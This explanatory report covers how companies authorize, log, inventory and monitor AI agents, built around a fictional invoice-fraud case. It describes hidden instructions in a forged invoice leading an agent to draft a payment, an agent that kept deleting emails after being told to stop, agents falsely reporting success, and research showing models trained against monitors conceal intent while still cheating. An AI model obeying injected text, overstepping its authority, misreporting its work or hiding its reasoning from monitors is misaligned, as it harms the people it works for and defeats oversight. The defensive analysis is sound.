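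A company can also check rules at every call, which lets it control details that scopes don't cover. Maria's employer might allow any draft payment to a bank account that has been on file for a month and stop all others. Someone has to write and maintain these rules. They work only if the system has correct labels for what each tool does, since a wrong label can let through a dangerous call that a rule should have stopped. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 tools it had not seen, its labels for what a tool does matched the human labels exactly 69% of the time, and it got the main action right 90% of the time. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so results on ordinary ones might be better.

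Some products use a model to judge each call instead of applying fixed rules. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In deliberately ambiguous scenarios, the system missed 81% of the actions it should have caught. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the check, because the agent made them by editing files. Another system Tallam describes, which applies fixed rules to a record of how calls and results depend on one another, raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

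### Asking a person to approve

A company can reserve some actions for human approval, as Maria's employer does with payments. The software around the model has to enforce this, because an instruction is only more text for the model to read, and the model may not follow it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

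An enforced approval step has a different weakness: people approve things they shouldn't. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants judged every action themselves, some relied on a model to review the actions, and others set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

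The people with standing rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group. The figures imply that about 60% of overreaching actions went ahead under standing rules, and about 40% when people judged every action. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted setup time. A finance manager with real money at stake might be more careful than these participants, although the manager in Maria's company had thirty other drafts to approve.

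*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on a mode that allows everything to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The data covers only incidents, so it can't show how often approval works.

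A long record of approvals is weak evidence that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because it may find another way to do the same thing.

Better approval prompts might help. Changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier may each be permitted, but together they can amount to fraud, and a screen that shows only the current request hides the connection. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links a request to earlier actions and shows what they would do together. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a design by their company, ChainIT, that ties an approval to the exact payment. The system computes a fingerprint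 from details such as the payee, account and amount, and issues a single-use credential for that payment. If anyone changes the account after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches. The design would not help if a manager approved the wrong account.

### Permissions that pass through several agents

Tallam uses the term authorization propagation for the task of keeping limits intact while agents delegate work, retrieve data and combine results. One difficulty is deciding how much authority each agent inherits. Another is that combining permitted sources may reveal something that no single source does. Tallam cites research in which agents linked anonymized interviews to named people through a series of individually permissible web searches. Permissions can also change during the work.

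Tallam derives seven requirements from this. Agents need their own identities, and delegation must be explicit and limited. Systems must check permission at every data retrieval and be able to restrict which sources an agent combines. They must keep one complete record of each workflow, check permissions at deliberately chosen times, and be able to trace every result of improper access.

Tallam observed three faults in one commercial AI platform, none of which involved an attacker. In the first, the software failed to connect a user's session to a workspace and silently continued with access that was not limited to that workspace. In the second, the system reported that a user had entered a restricted workspace when the restriction had not taken effect. In the third, the platform checked the credentials of add-on components but not whether their packaged code was genuine. The engineers fixed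 the first two by making the request fail whenever the restriction failed. Three faults in one system are little evidence of how common such failures are, but they show that ordinary error handling can widen an agent's permissions without anyone noticing.

Several designs require permissions to shrink as they pass from one agent to the next. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a delegated permission cannot last longer than the permission it came from. *AGENTCAP* also keeps the action and resource the same, prevents the number of allowed calls from increasing, and reduces the number of further delegations allowed.

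When an agent delegates a permission to several others, they can together exceed the original limit even if each stays within its own. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each buys an item, so the company gets two. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before it acts, with the check and the reservation in one indivisible step. A retry after a timeout can also exceed the limit. Ordinary software gives each operation a fixed identifier so that the receiving service can recognize a repeat. But an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the request or switching tools, and the second attempt may then have a different identifier.

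Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep permissions in a central graph instead of inside tokens. The graph records relationships such as "Maria can view this folder" and "Maria has delegated to this agent". An agent gets access only if it has an active session in the right area of the company and a chain of delegations leads back to a person who has the permission. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, no agent can gain access without such a chain. The proof does not by itself guarantee that the person the chain leads back to is the one whose task the agent is doing.

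Speed tests of the design used synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with about 786,000 relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a minority of checks were much slower. These figures suggest that checking every access is practical. The tests did not measure whether companies can keep such a graph of relationships accurate.

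### Withdrawing permission midway

Suppose Maria moves to another department at 09:15, while the agents are still working. Disabling her sign-in token may not stop them. The standard by Jones and colleagues treats a token exchange as a one-time event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one. A product may pass a revocation along the chain, but the standard does not make this automatic.

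The finance system may also have no way to learn of the change. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that revocation is extremely hard or impossible if a system checks tokens entirely on its own. The system can ask a central service whether each token is still valid, or the company can issue tokens that last about five minutes and refuse to renew them. Both options add delay. In Ibrahim and Li's design, an administrator deletes the delegation from the graph and the next check fails. But the agent may keep its access if another clerk with the same permission has also delegated to it.

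Even prompt revocation can't undo work that is already finished. Zhou and Zhang argue that its effect depends on how far an operation has got. For the invoice agents, this would mean:

| Stage when Maria's grant ends | What revocation does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not read the supplier file | Blocks the read, if the file's system checks the current grant | Nothing from this step |
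| The agent has read the file | Blocks further reads | A copy in the agent's working data |
| The agent has submitted the draft payment | Does not cancel the draft | The finance system must cancel it |
| The request timed out with no reply | Blocks a retry | The company must find out whether the draft exists |
| The agent has emailed supplier details to an outsider | Cannot recall them | The outsider has the details |

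The company also has to choose when to check permissions, and Tallam compares the options. Checking only at the start is simple but misses later changes. Checking at every access catches those changes but may leave a task half finished. Checking before delivery keeps an unauthorized result from reaching the user, but all the agent's work may be wasted.

### A misled agent with valid permissions

Suppose the paper merchant's invoice is a forgery, and hidden text in it leads the agent to treat the new bank account as having passed all checks. The agent's token is valid for drafting payments, so the £8,400 draft would pass the finance system's permission check.

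Narrow permissions limit what the attacker can achieve. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a document-reading agent that finds a malicious instruction to push a company's code into production but can't comply because it has permission only to read. But the invoice agent's job is to draft payments, so narrow permissions don't prevent the attack that matters most. For this reason, Tallam treats prompt injection and authorization as separate problems and argues that solving one would not solve the other.

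Some researchers try to narrow the gap by tracking where information comes from. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps an agent make a permitted choice and information that is allowed to change what is permitted. For example, an invoice can supply the amount of a payment, while a rule requires the bank account to come from the supplier file. The survey describes systems that check the origin of sensitive values before a tool runs. These systems depend on accurate labels for each source. The bank account rule would have stopped the £8,400 draft before it reached Maria's manager, as long as the supplier file still held the old account. If either agent could update that file based on the same email, the forged account would pass the check.

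## What must be recorded so that an agent's actions can be inspected?

When the paper merchant calls after five weeks, Maria's employer has to reconstruct about fifteen seconds of work by two agents. Both agents had valid identities and tokens, so checking their credentials again won't explain the payment. The company needs records of what the agents read, what they did and who agreed to it.

### The fields of a useful record

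Graeber judges a log entry by whether it helps establish who acted, what they did, when, in which environment, from which network address and by what means. An agent's record has to include more than this, because a model chose the steps and its choices depended on the text it received.

| What to record | Question it answers | Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and run | Which program acted, and in which run? | `invoice-agent`, run 7f3a |
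| Person | For whom? | maria |
| Authority | What was the agent allowed to do? | Token for drafting payments until 09:30 |
| Instructions and model version | Which configuration made the choice? | Fingerprint of the instructions, exact model name |
| Information read | What did the agent have in front of it? | The invoice email and the supplier entry as it stood that morning |
| Tool and inputs | What did the agent try to do? | `draft_payment`, £8,400, account ending 7720 |
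| Result | What happened? | Draft 4471 created |
| Approval | Who agreed, and to what? | The manager's name and the details on the screen |
| Time | In what order did things happen? | 09:02:24 on 2 November 2026 |

The record must include the agent's instructions and model version because both can change while the agent's name stays the same. A fingerprint of the instructions can show that they have changed, but the company must also keep the text to find out what the old instructions were.

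The record also needs to show both the model requested and the model that responded, because a program may request a model by a general name and receive a particular dated version. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide by a database vendor, describes separate fields for each.

The record needs a copy or version number of the information the agent read, because a link is often not enough. If the record only links to a merchant's entry in the supplier file, an investigator who follows the link months later will see the current entry, which may differ from the one the agent read. Inputs and results also need separate fields, because a request that timed out has inputs but no known result.

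### A trace across both agents

A trace is the linked record of one agent run. Each step in it is called a span, and each span carries its own number and the number of the span that caused it. This is a shortened trace of Maria's case, without most of the model calls:

```
Trace 7f3a    2 November 2026    started by maria

Span Parent Time     Agent         Step                            Result
01   -      09:02:10 invoice-agent start "process invoices"        -
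02   01     09:02:11 invoice-agent read_email(318)                 £8,400, account ending 7720
03   01     09:02:13 invoice-agent model call                      chose look_up_supplier
04   01     09:02:14 invoice-agent look_up_supplier(merchant)      account on file: 1046
05   01     09:02:16 invoice-agent ask bank-check about 7720       "details are fine"
06   05     09:02:17 bank-check    read_supplier_file(merchant)    account on file: 1046
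07   05     09:02:19 bank-check    model call                      "details are fine"
08   01     09:02:24 invoice-agent draft_payment(£8,400, 7720)     draft 4471 created
```

Spans 06 and 07 show where the check failed. The second agent read the supplier file, found the old account number and still answered that the new details were fine. An investigator would next want to read the full text the model received in span 07, because it might include a hidden instruction copied from the invoice.

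The two agents' steps appear in one trace only because `invoice-agent` sent the trace number and its own span number with its question. Without these numbers, according to Greptime, when an agent calls a tool over MCP, the agent's software produces one trace and the tool's server produces another, with nothing connecting them. The W3C Trace Context web standard defines how to pass these numbers, but both sides have to support it.

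### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for records of how software runs. In April 2024 it formed a group to standardize records of calls to AI models, and the group now also covers agents, tools and MCP. Its conventions standardize the names of operations, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and of details, such as the model's name and the amount of text processed.

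The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release, so field names can change. For example, the field for the model provider was `gen_ai.system` until version 1.37 replaced it with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says that programs built for version 1.36 or earlier should not change their default output. Two products can therefore follow OpenTelemetry but store the same fact under different names, and an auditor who searches for only one name will miss records.

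Even with a standard format, someone has to add recording code to each part of the system. Wang points out that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses any planning or tool use inside the agent's own software.

The greatest limitation for Maria's employer would be that the conventions leave out the content of prompts and answers unless the company turns it on. They also allow tool inputs and results only where the company's privacy policy permits. With those fields empty, the trace would show that `draft_payment` ran at 09:02:24 but not the amount or the account. Greptime's walk-through of the conventions also includes no field for the authority behind an action or for a manager's approval, so a company that wants to record those would probably have to add its own fields.

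### Joining the trace to other logs

The agent's software writes the trace, which gives the most detail about how the work unfolded, but an attacker who controlled that software could falsify it. When the identity provider issues a token, it writes a sign-in log showing who received access, on whose behalf and with what scopes. That log normally doesn't show what the agent then did in the finance system. The finance system's own log shows what changed there. Because the agent's software doesn't write this log, it is the best evidence that draft 4471 exists, but it can't show what either agent read beforehand.

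An investigator joins the three by finding identifiers that they share:

1. The finance log has an entry for draft 4471, with the time, the ID of the token that the agent presented and the ID of the request.
2. The token ID leads to the sign-in log, which shows when the identity provider issued the token and that it covered drafting payments for Maria.
3. The request ID leads to span 08 and so to the whole of trace 7f3a.
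4. The draft number leads to a later entry in the finance log, where the manager approved the payment.

An agent's actions can be inspected later only if each system recorded the identifiers involved at the time. Entra can include the ID of an agent's parent application in the agent's token, and *How to Identify AI Agents in Entra Tokens using Facet Claims* recommends that applications receiving the token log this ID. The guide warns against using the ID to grant access, since several agents may share it.

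In Graeber's test with the invoice email, an investigator could link the logs and trace the agent's authority back to the user's consent. The mail log contained a token ID that also appeared in the sign-in log and in the log of calls to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Microsoft's directory and services. A separate request ID identified the exact call that sent the email. Another log recorded the user's consent to the agent, given about 21 minutes before the email went out.

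### The gap in Entra's audit logs

In June 2026, Microsoft's FAQ for Entra Agent ID stated that audit logs did not by default distinguish agent identities from other identities. These logs record changes to the directory, such as a new account or a new password. They showed agents' actions as those of ordinary service principals or users.

To find out whether an agent was involved, an administrator had to look up the log entry's ID through Microsoft Graph and check the type of object returned, or use a correlation ID to find the matching sign-in. The log of calls to Microsoft Graph had the same gap and needed similar matching. A lookup also depends on what is in the directory now, so it may fail for an agent that the company has since deleted.

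Microsoft's documentation was inconsistent, however. By the end of May, another Microsoft page already described two new audit log fields. `agentType` shows whether an identity is an agent, and `blueprintId` shows which template it came from. According to that page, any `agentType` value other than `notAgentic` means an agent was involved.

Graeber found on 7 May that the audit log had fields for identifying agents, but their values were wrong. In the test, an agent called Agent001 added a password to a blueprint, which could have let an attacker take over other agents. The audit entry marked both the agent and the blueprint as `notAgentic` and left `blueprintId` empty. Anyone filtering the log for agents would have missed the change.

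The entry also had no network address. It shared the agent's ID with the other logs, but had no token or request ID to identify a single call. Graeber had to look for a Microsoft Graph call of the right kind, made by the same agent at about the right time, and chose one from 59 seconds earlier. That call led to a sign-in record, which did identify Agent001 as an agent. Matching by time is risky. The published audit entry contains the ID of a production blueprint, but the call contains the ID of a development blueprint, so the two may not describe the same change.

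The FAQ probably no longer describes the log's format correctly. A September 2026 version of Microsoft's logs page, for its cloud in China, still lists both fields. It is less certain that Entra now fills them in correctly. Graeber tested a preview, and the product had become generally available by June (Graewer, 2026, *Detecting AI agents and non-human identities in Microsoft Sentinel*), so Microsoft may have fixed the fault. A company can check its own tenant by having a known agent make a harmless change and then reading the log entry.

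Agents are easier to find in the sign-in logs, for which Microsoft had already announced an agent filter in 2025. But Graewer warns of a blind spot around "classic" agents, which were built before agent identities existed. If an agent is registered as an ordinary application, even a correct `agentType` field would mark it as `notAgentic`.

### Detecting changes to a record

If someone at Maria's company edits the log to hide the failed check, a hash chain makes the edit detectable. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct another text with the same fingerprint.

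Each entry's fingerprint covers both its own text and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

- F₁ = hash(entry 1)
- F₂ = hash(entry 2 + F₁)
- F₃ = hash(entry 3 + F₂)

With made-up fingerprints, much shorter than real ones, three entries from the trace might look like this:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:17 `bank-check` reads account on file: 1046 | none | `a91c` |
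| 2 | 09:02:19 `bank-check` answers "details are fine" | `a91c` | `5e07` |
| 3 | 09:02:24 `invoice-agent` drafts payment to 7720 | `5e07` | `c3f2` |

If someone changes 1046 to 7720 in entry 1, its fingerprint changes, perhaps to `08bd`. Entry 2 still contains the old fingerprint, `a91c`, so the mismatch is visible. A forger could recalculate all three fingerprints to make the chain consistent, but it would no longer end in `c3f2`. The forger could also delete entry 3, leaving a shorter chain with no visible fault. The company therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside the forger's control, such as an external auditor, who can later compare it with the log.

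A match shows that these entries are the same, and in the same order, as when the auditor received `c3f2`. It can't show that the entries were true. Entry 2 is an accurate record of a wrong answer, and if the agent's software had written a false account number in entry 1 at the start, the chain would have protected that too. It also can't show that the software recorded everything, because the chain would look complete even if `bank-check` had made another call that nobody logged.

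Comparing independent records can expose some omissions. An auditor could list every draft in the finance log and look for the matching span in a trace. If a draft has no matching span, either an agent or a person acted outside the recorded process, or the recording failed. This comparison might miss an agent that only read a file, unless the system that stores the file logs reads.

Microsoft states that nobody can change or delete the audit log entries its systems generate. Customers have only the assurance of the company that runs the log. With a hash chain, an outsider who holds a fingerprint can check the log independently. Customers who export their logs also have to protect the copies. Booth and colleagues asked the public how agents could log both their actions and their intent in a way that others can verify. A hash chain helps verify actions, but verifying intent is harder.

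### A model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. If `bank-check` had written "the merchant has confirmed the new account", an investigator would have a useful lead and could look for the confirmation, but the sentence would be weaker evidence of what caused the agent's answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rates may be higher or lower for newer models, but the experiment shows that plausible reasoning can omit something that determined the answer. If hidden text in the invoice had misled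 `bank-check`, its reasoning might not mention that text.

A model's reasoning can still help to reveal misconduct, so incriminating statements in it deserve attention. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to detect cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it had access to the other model's reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs. But when the researchers trained the model heavily to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to conceal its intentions and continued to cheat. The absence of incriminating statements is therefore poor evidence that a model did nothing wrong.

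An investigator may have no record of an agent's reasoning. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions do not expose a model's private reasoning, so a trace can contain only what the provider makes available.

A better way to test whether the suspicious text caused the approval is to run the model again with and without that text. To do this, the company needs the full input to span 07 and access to the same model version. It has to run each input many times because the model's choices depend partly on chance. If the model approves the account in 90 of 100 runs with the text and in 2 of 100 without it, the text very probably caused the approval. The test is impossible if the company recorded only the names of the tools and the times.

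### How much to record

The content an investigator most needs is often sensitive, and a company should be especially reluctant to copy it. An invoice agent's prompts contain supplier emails and bank details, and a personnel agent would handle salaries and medical notes. If the company stores full traces in a system that every engineer can open, engineers without payroll access could read payroll data there. Tool inputs may also contain passwords or tokens that a reader of the trace could use.

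According to Greptime, the OpenTelemetry conventions let a company leave content out, store it in the trace itself, or store it separately and put only a link in the trace. Storing content in the trace is convenient, but everyone with access to the trace can read it. Separate storage can have its own access rules and deletion dates, and the conventions recommend it for systems in regular use that handle sensitive data or large volumes. Wang advises companies to filter content before it leaves their systems and to decide in advance who may retrieve it. But filtering can remove evidence. If a filter masks every bank account number, the trace no longer shows that the account ending in 7720 differed from the one ending in 1046. Keeping the last four digits would avoid this.

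Full recording also takes more space than the length of a task suggests, because an agent's software sends the model the whole text so far at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process), ten model calls contain 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens of input, of which only 10,000 are new. Storing each new piece once and linking to it avoids most of the repetition. A company can also save money by keeping only a sample of traces, which is enough to measure speed or cost. But if it keeps one trace in ten, it will probably not have the one for draft 4471.

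An investigation can fail because good records were not kept long enough. Microsoft lets customers with premium licences see 30 days of Entra activity data. The merchant called after 35 days, so the sign-in record would be unavailable unless Maria's employer had exported it to Azure Monitor or another tool that could keep it longer. Some laws also set minimum retention periods for certain records.

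A company could keep identifiers, times, tool names, payment details and approvals for years, and delete full prompts after a few months unless someone has opened an investigation. If it also keeps a fingerprint of each deleted text, it can later check whether a surviving copy, such as the invoice email in Maria's mailbox, is exactly the text that the agent read.

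## How do companies find their agents and watch them at work?

Maria's employer can use an agent's records only if it knows the agent exists. The first step is an agent registry, which lists a company's agents with their owners, tools and permissions.

### Filling the registry

The simplest method is to register each agent when someone creates it. Microsoft automatically registers agents that customers build with its tools, such as Copilot Studio and Foundry, and lists them in its Agent 365 product. According to Microsoft, a Foundry agent appears there once a developer publishes it, so an unpublished test agent may be missing even if it can already read real invoices.

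The registry can copy the list of agents built on another platform. An administrator chooses the platform and region, enters a credential and starts the synchronization manually, so the list can easily be weeks out of date. In June 2026, Microsoft supported this for Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie, and planned to add scheduled synchronization. The connection also needs protection, because the AWS key that Microsoft asks for lets its holder run and delete agents as well as list them. In November, Microsoft announced a way to connect supported platforms without storing a key.

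Neither method finds an agent that an employee has installed on a laptop. Microsoft's security software, Defender, scans for these agents. According to Microsoft, it recognizes a list of supported products, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw, on Windows devices that the employer has enrolled. It would miss an agent on a contractor's own computer, or one that a developer wrote from scratch. Network traffic can reveal some of the agents that Defender misses. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, which announced the launch of Agent 365, describes network controls that help identify AI services the employer has not approved.

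Finding an agent doesn't show whether anyone approved it. Google Cloud offers an inventory of all the agents in a customer's organization. Hemrajani wrote in *What's new in IAM* that the inventory would soon separate approved agents from shadow agents, which staff use without approval. Until an inventory can do this, somebody has to compare its list with a list of approved agents.

Registries also accumulate agents that should have been removed. RCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026) reports that Microsoft's administrators use the registry to find agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner. Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves, and keeps a team's agents only as long as someone is confirmed to be accountable for them.

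### What the count of 50 million shows

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft reported that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. That is too many to check each one by hand. The total is a poor guide to how many agents do useful work or have been reviewed. Microsoft's own tools add agents automatically, so an agent can enter the registry without a review. An experiment that an employee tried once in June could count as much as an agent that drafts hundreds of payments a day. Microsoft's dashboard shows registered agents separately from active users and hours of running time, so a customer can compare these figures for its own agents.

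The total also depends on what counts as one agent. Defender counts one agent for each combination of user, device and product, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one laptop is a single entry. Forty copies of an invoice agent may also share one Entra identity.

Most importantly, the count can't include agents that nobody has found, so it can't show what share of companies' agents are under control. A company could estimate its own share by checking its registry against an independent list, such as a list of every program that called an AI model in the past month.

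### Where a company can watch from

Once a company has found an agent, it can watch it from several places. Each gives a different view of Maria's invoices.

| Where the company watches | What it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | The invoice text, the model calls and each tool call | Anything the software doesn't record, or that an attacker who controls it falsifies |
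| At a gateway | The question to `bank-check` and the request to draft a payment | Calls that take another route, and steps inside the agent's own software |
| At the identity provider | The request for a token, with its scopes | What the agent does with the token, and any use of a copied API key |
| On the device | Programs, files and network connections on a clerk's laptop | Agents that run in the cloud, and devices the company has not enrolled |
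| In the finance system | Draft 4471 and the account that created it | What the agent read beforehand, and what it did in other systems |

A gateway is a checkpoint for an agent's calls to tools and other agents. It can stop a call as well as record it. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a gateway that uses the registry as a list of approved destinations and blocks any connection that no policy allows. It can also scan prompts and tool results for planted instructions or confidential data. A company can first run its access rules in a trial mode that lists the calls they would have blocked. For Maria's employer, that list would show whether a new rule would stop legitimate payments.

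If `invoice-agent` still had an old API key and a direct connection to the finance system, calls over that connection would bypass the gateway and not be logged there. The gateway might also allow the £8,400 draft, because it couldn't detect the wrong account without the supplier file.

Monitoring on the device matters most for agents that run under an employee's own account, because other systems may be unable to tell the agent's actions from the employee's. Defender can monitor supported agents as they run and block malicious instructions before the agents act on them.

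### Detecting harmful behaviour

Software has to pick out the few suspicious actions from all this activity. The oldest method is a fixed rule, which compares each action with a pattern or limit set in advance. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of fixed rules, an AI model that judged each step, and a combination of rules and model on 216 runs by coding agents. In half of the runs, the agent did something harmful, such as stealing data or deleting a database.

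| Detector | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Detections that came in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% |
| 23 categories of behavioural limits | 24% | 25% | 8% |
| Text patterns, with an AI model for unclear steps | 76% | 44% | 40% |
| AI model on every step | 95% | 5.6% | 89% |

An alarm counted as timely if it went off at the first harmful step or within the next three. The text patterns usually failed this test because ordinary commands triggered them, on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong.

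The AI model did far better, but other AI models had generated the runs, which were tidier than real logs. The poor results for general security patterns are also weak evidence about narrow business rules, such as one that checks each payment against the supplier file. However, a narrow rule works only if someone has thought of the danger beforehand.

A monitor can instead learn how agents normally behave and flag departures, such as an invoice agent that starts to open personnel files. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested such monitors on two outside collections of agent runs. In one, with 1,882 runs, a monitor ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a healthy one about 75% of the time, but at an alarm threshold set for a 5% budget, it detected only 4.8% of the failures. In the other, it detected 31% of the unsafe runs. A company should therefore set the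 threshold using its own agents' runs. Because these monitors respond to what an agent does, they can miss problems in what it writes, such as the wrong answer from `bank-check`.

AI models can read that text, but they aren't always good at spotting false statements in it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines runs in which an agent wrongly reports success. When each detector could flag 10% of runs for human review, a small statistical classifier found 72% of the false successes, while the best AI judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models had difficulty recognizing abnormal runs and that a specially trained detector did better. The AI model in the *StepShield* test probably had an easier task, because deleting a database looks dangerous, while a false "details are fine" looks like any other answer.

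### Checking each action before it runs

Vendors of coding agents now use AI models to approve or block actions as they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in two stages. A fast stage, which tends to block when in doubt, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower stage reconsiders only the flagged actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. But among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, adding the slower stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

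The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

An outside test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 software operations tasks. Claude Code's permission checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions.

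The main cause was missing information. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't mention that colleagues' files were off limits. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. The researchers then added a short statement of the limits and had the checkers judge the same actions again. With the limits stated, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of the unauthorized actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of the permitted ones. Using stronger models did not consistently improve the results. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs.

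The researchers derived these statements from the benchmark's answer key, and a real company's rules will rarely be so complete. Still, Maria's employer might gain more from writing down the agent's limits than from buying a better monitor. The instruction "Process the invoices" leaves out the need to call the supplier before paying a new account, a rule that every clerk in the department may know.

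### The arithmetic of human review

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- Real alerts: 10 × 90% = 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 1% ≈ 1,000
- Total: about 1,009 alerts
- Review time at five minutes each: 5,045 minutes, or about 84 hours a day

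Reviewing the alerts would take twelve people seven hours each, and only one alert in 112 would be real. A detector that caught all 10 harmful actions would barely change the workload. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the total from 84 hours to about nine.

Published results can look better than results in real use because the tests contain a larger share of harmful cases. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of their AI model's alerts would be real if 8.1% of runs were harmful. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one alert in 500 would be real at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

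Reviewers also become less careful as they handle more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only 13.6% refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic was making a case for its own product. The testers were not protecting their own systems, so finance staff might do better, but each of the twelve reviewers would face 84 alerts a day.

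Risk tiers reduce the amount of checking by reserving the closest checks for the actions that could do the most damage. Claude Code lets an agent read files and search text without a check. It also allows unchecked edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later. Commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to the AI checker.

Suppose 2,000 of the company's 100,000 daily actions can move money, change supplier details or send information outside, and that 8 of the 10 harmful actions are among them. The company could check only those 2,000. With fewer actions to check, it could also use a more sensitive detector, such as one that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

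| Arrangement | Harmful actions found, on average | False alarms | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 100,000 actions | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 84 hours |
| Check the 2,000 high-risk actions | 7.2 of 10 | 20 | 2.3 hours |
| Check them with the more sensitive detector | 7.6 of 10 | 100 | 9 hours |

Tiers make review manageable, but nobody reviews the other 98,000 actions, which include two harmful ones. Random sampling would hardly help, because reviewing 200 of those actions would take almost 17 hours and have about a 0.4% chance of including either harmful one. Fixed rules that block an action without involving a person are more useful here, provided they rarely block legitimate work. The company also has to assign the tiers carefully, because even a file that an agent only reads might contain everyone's salary.

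Sending refusals back to the agent also saves reviewers' time. When Claude Code's checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach, so a false alarm usually means one retry. A person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This works for programming, where there is often another way to do a task. A supplier payment may have no safe alternative, in which case the agent should leave it for a clerk.

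### Stopping an agent

Maria's agents went from the request to the draft payment in 14 seconds. Five seconds passed between the wrong answer from `bank-check` and the draft, so no reviewer could have stepped in. Software has to block or hold actions this fast before they take effect. The payment had to wait for the manager's approval, but the manager had no warning about the changed account.

If an alert had arrived at 09:10, before the approval, the company would have had several things to do:

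1. Halt the current run, and turn off the mailbox trigger so that the next email doesn't start another.
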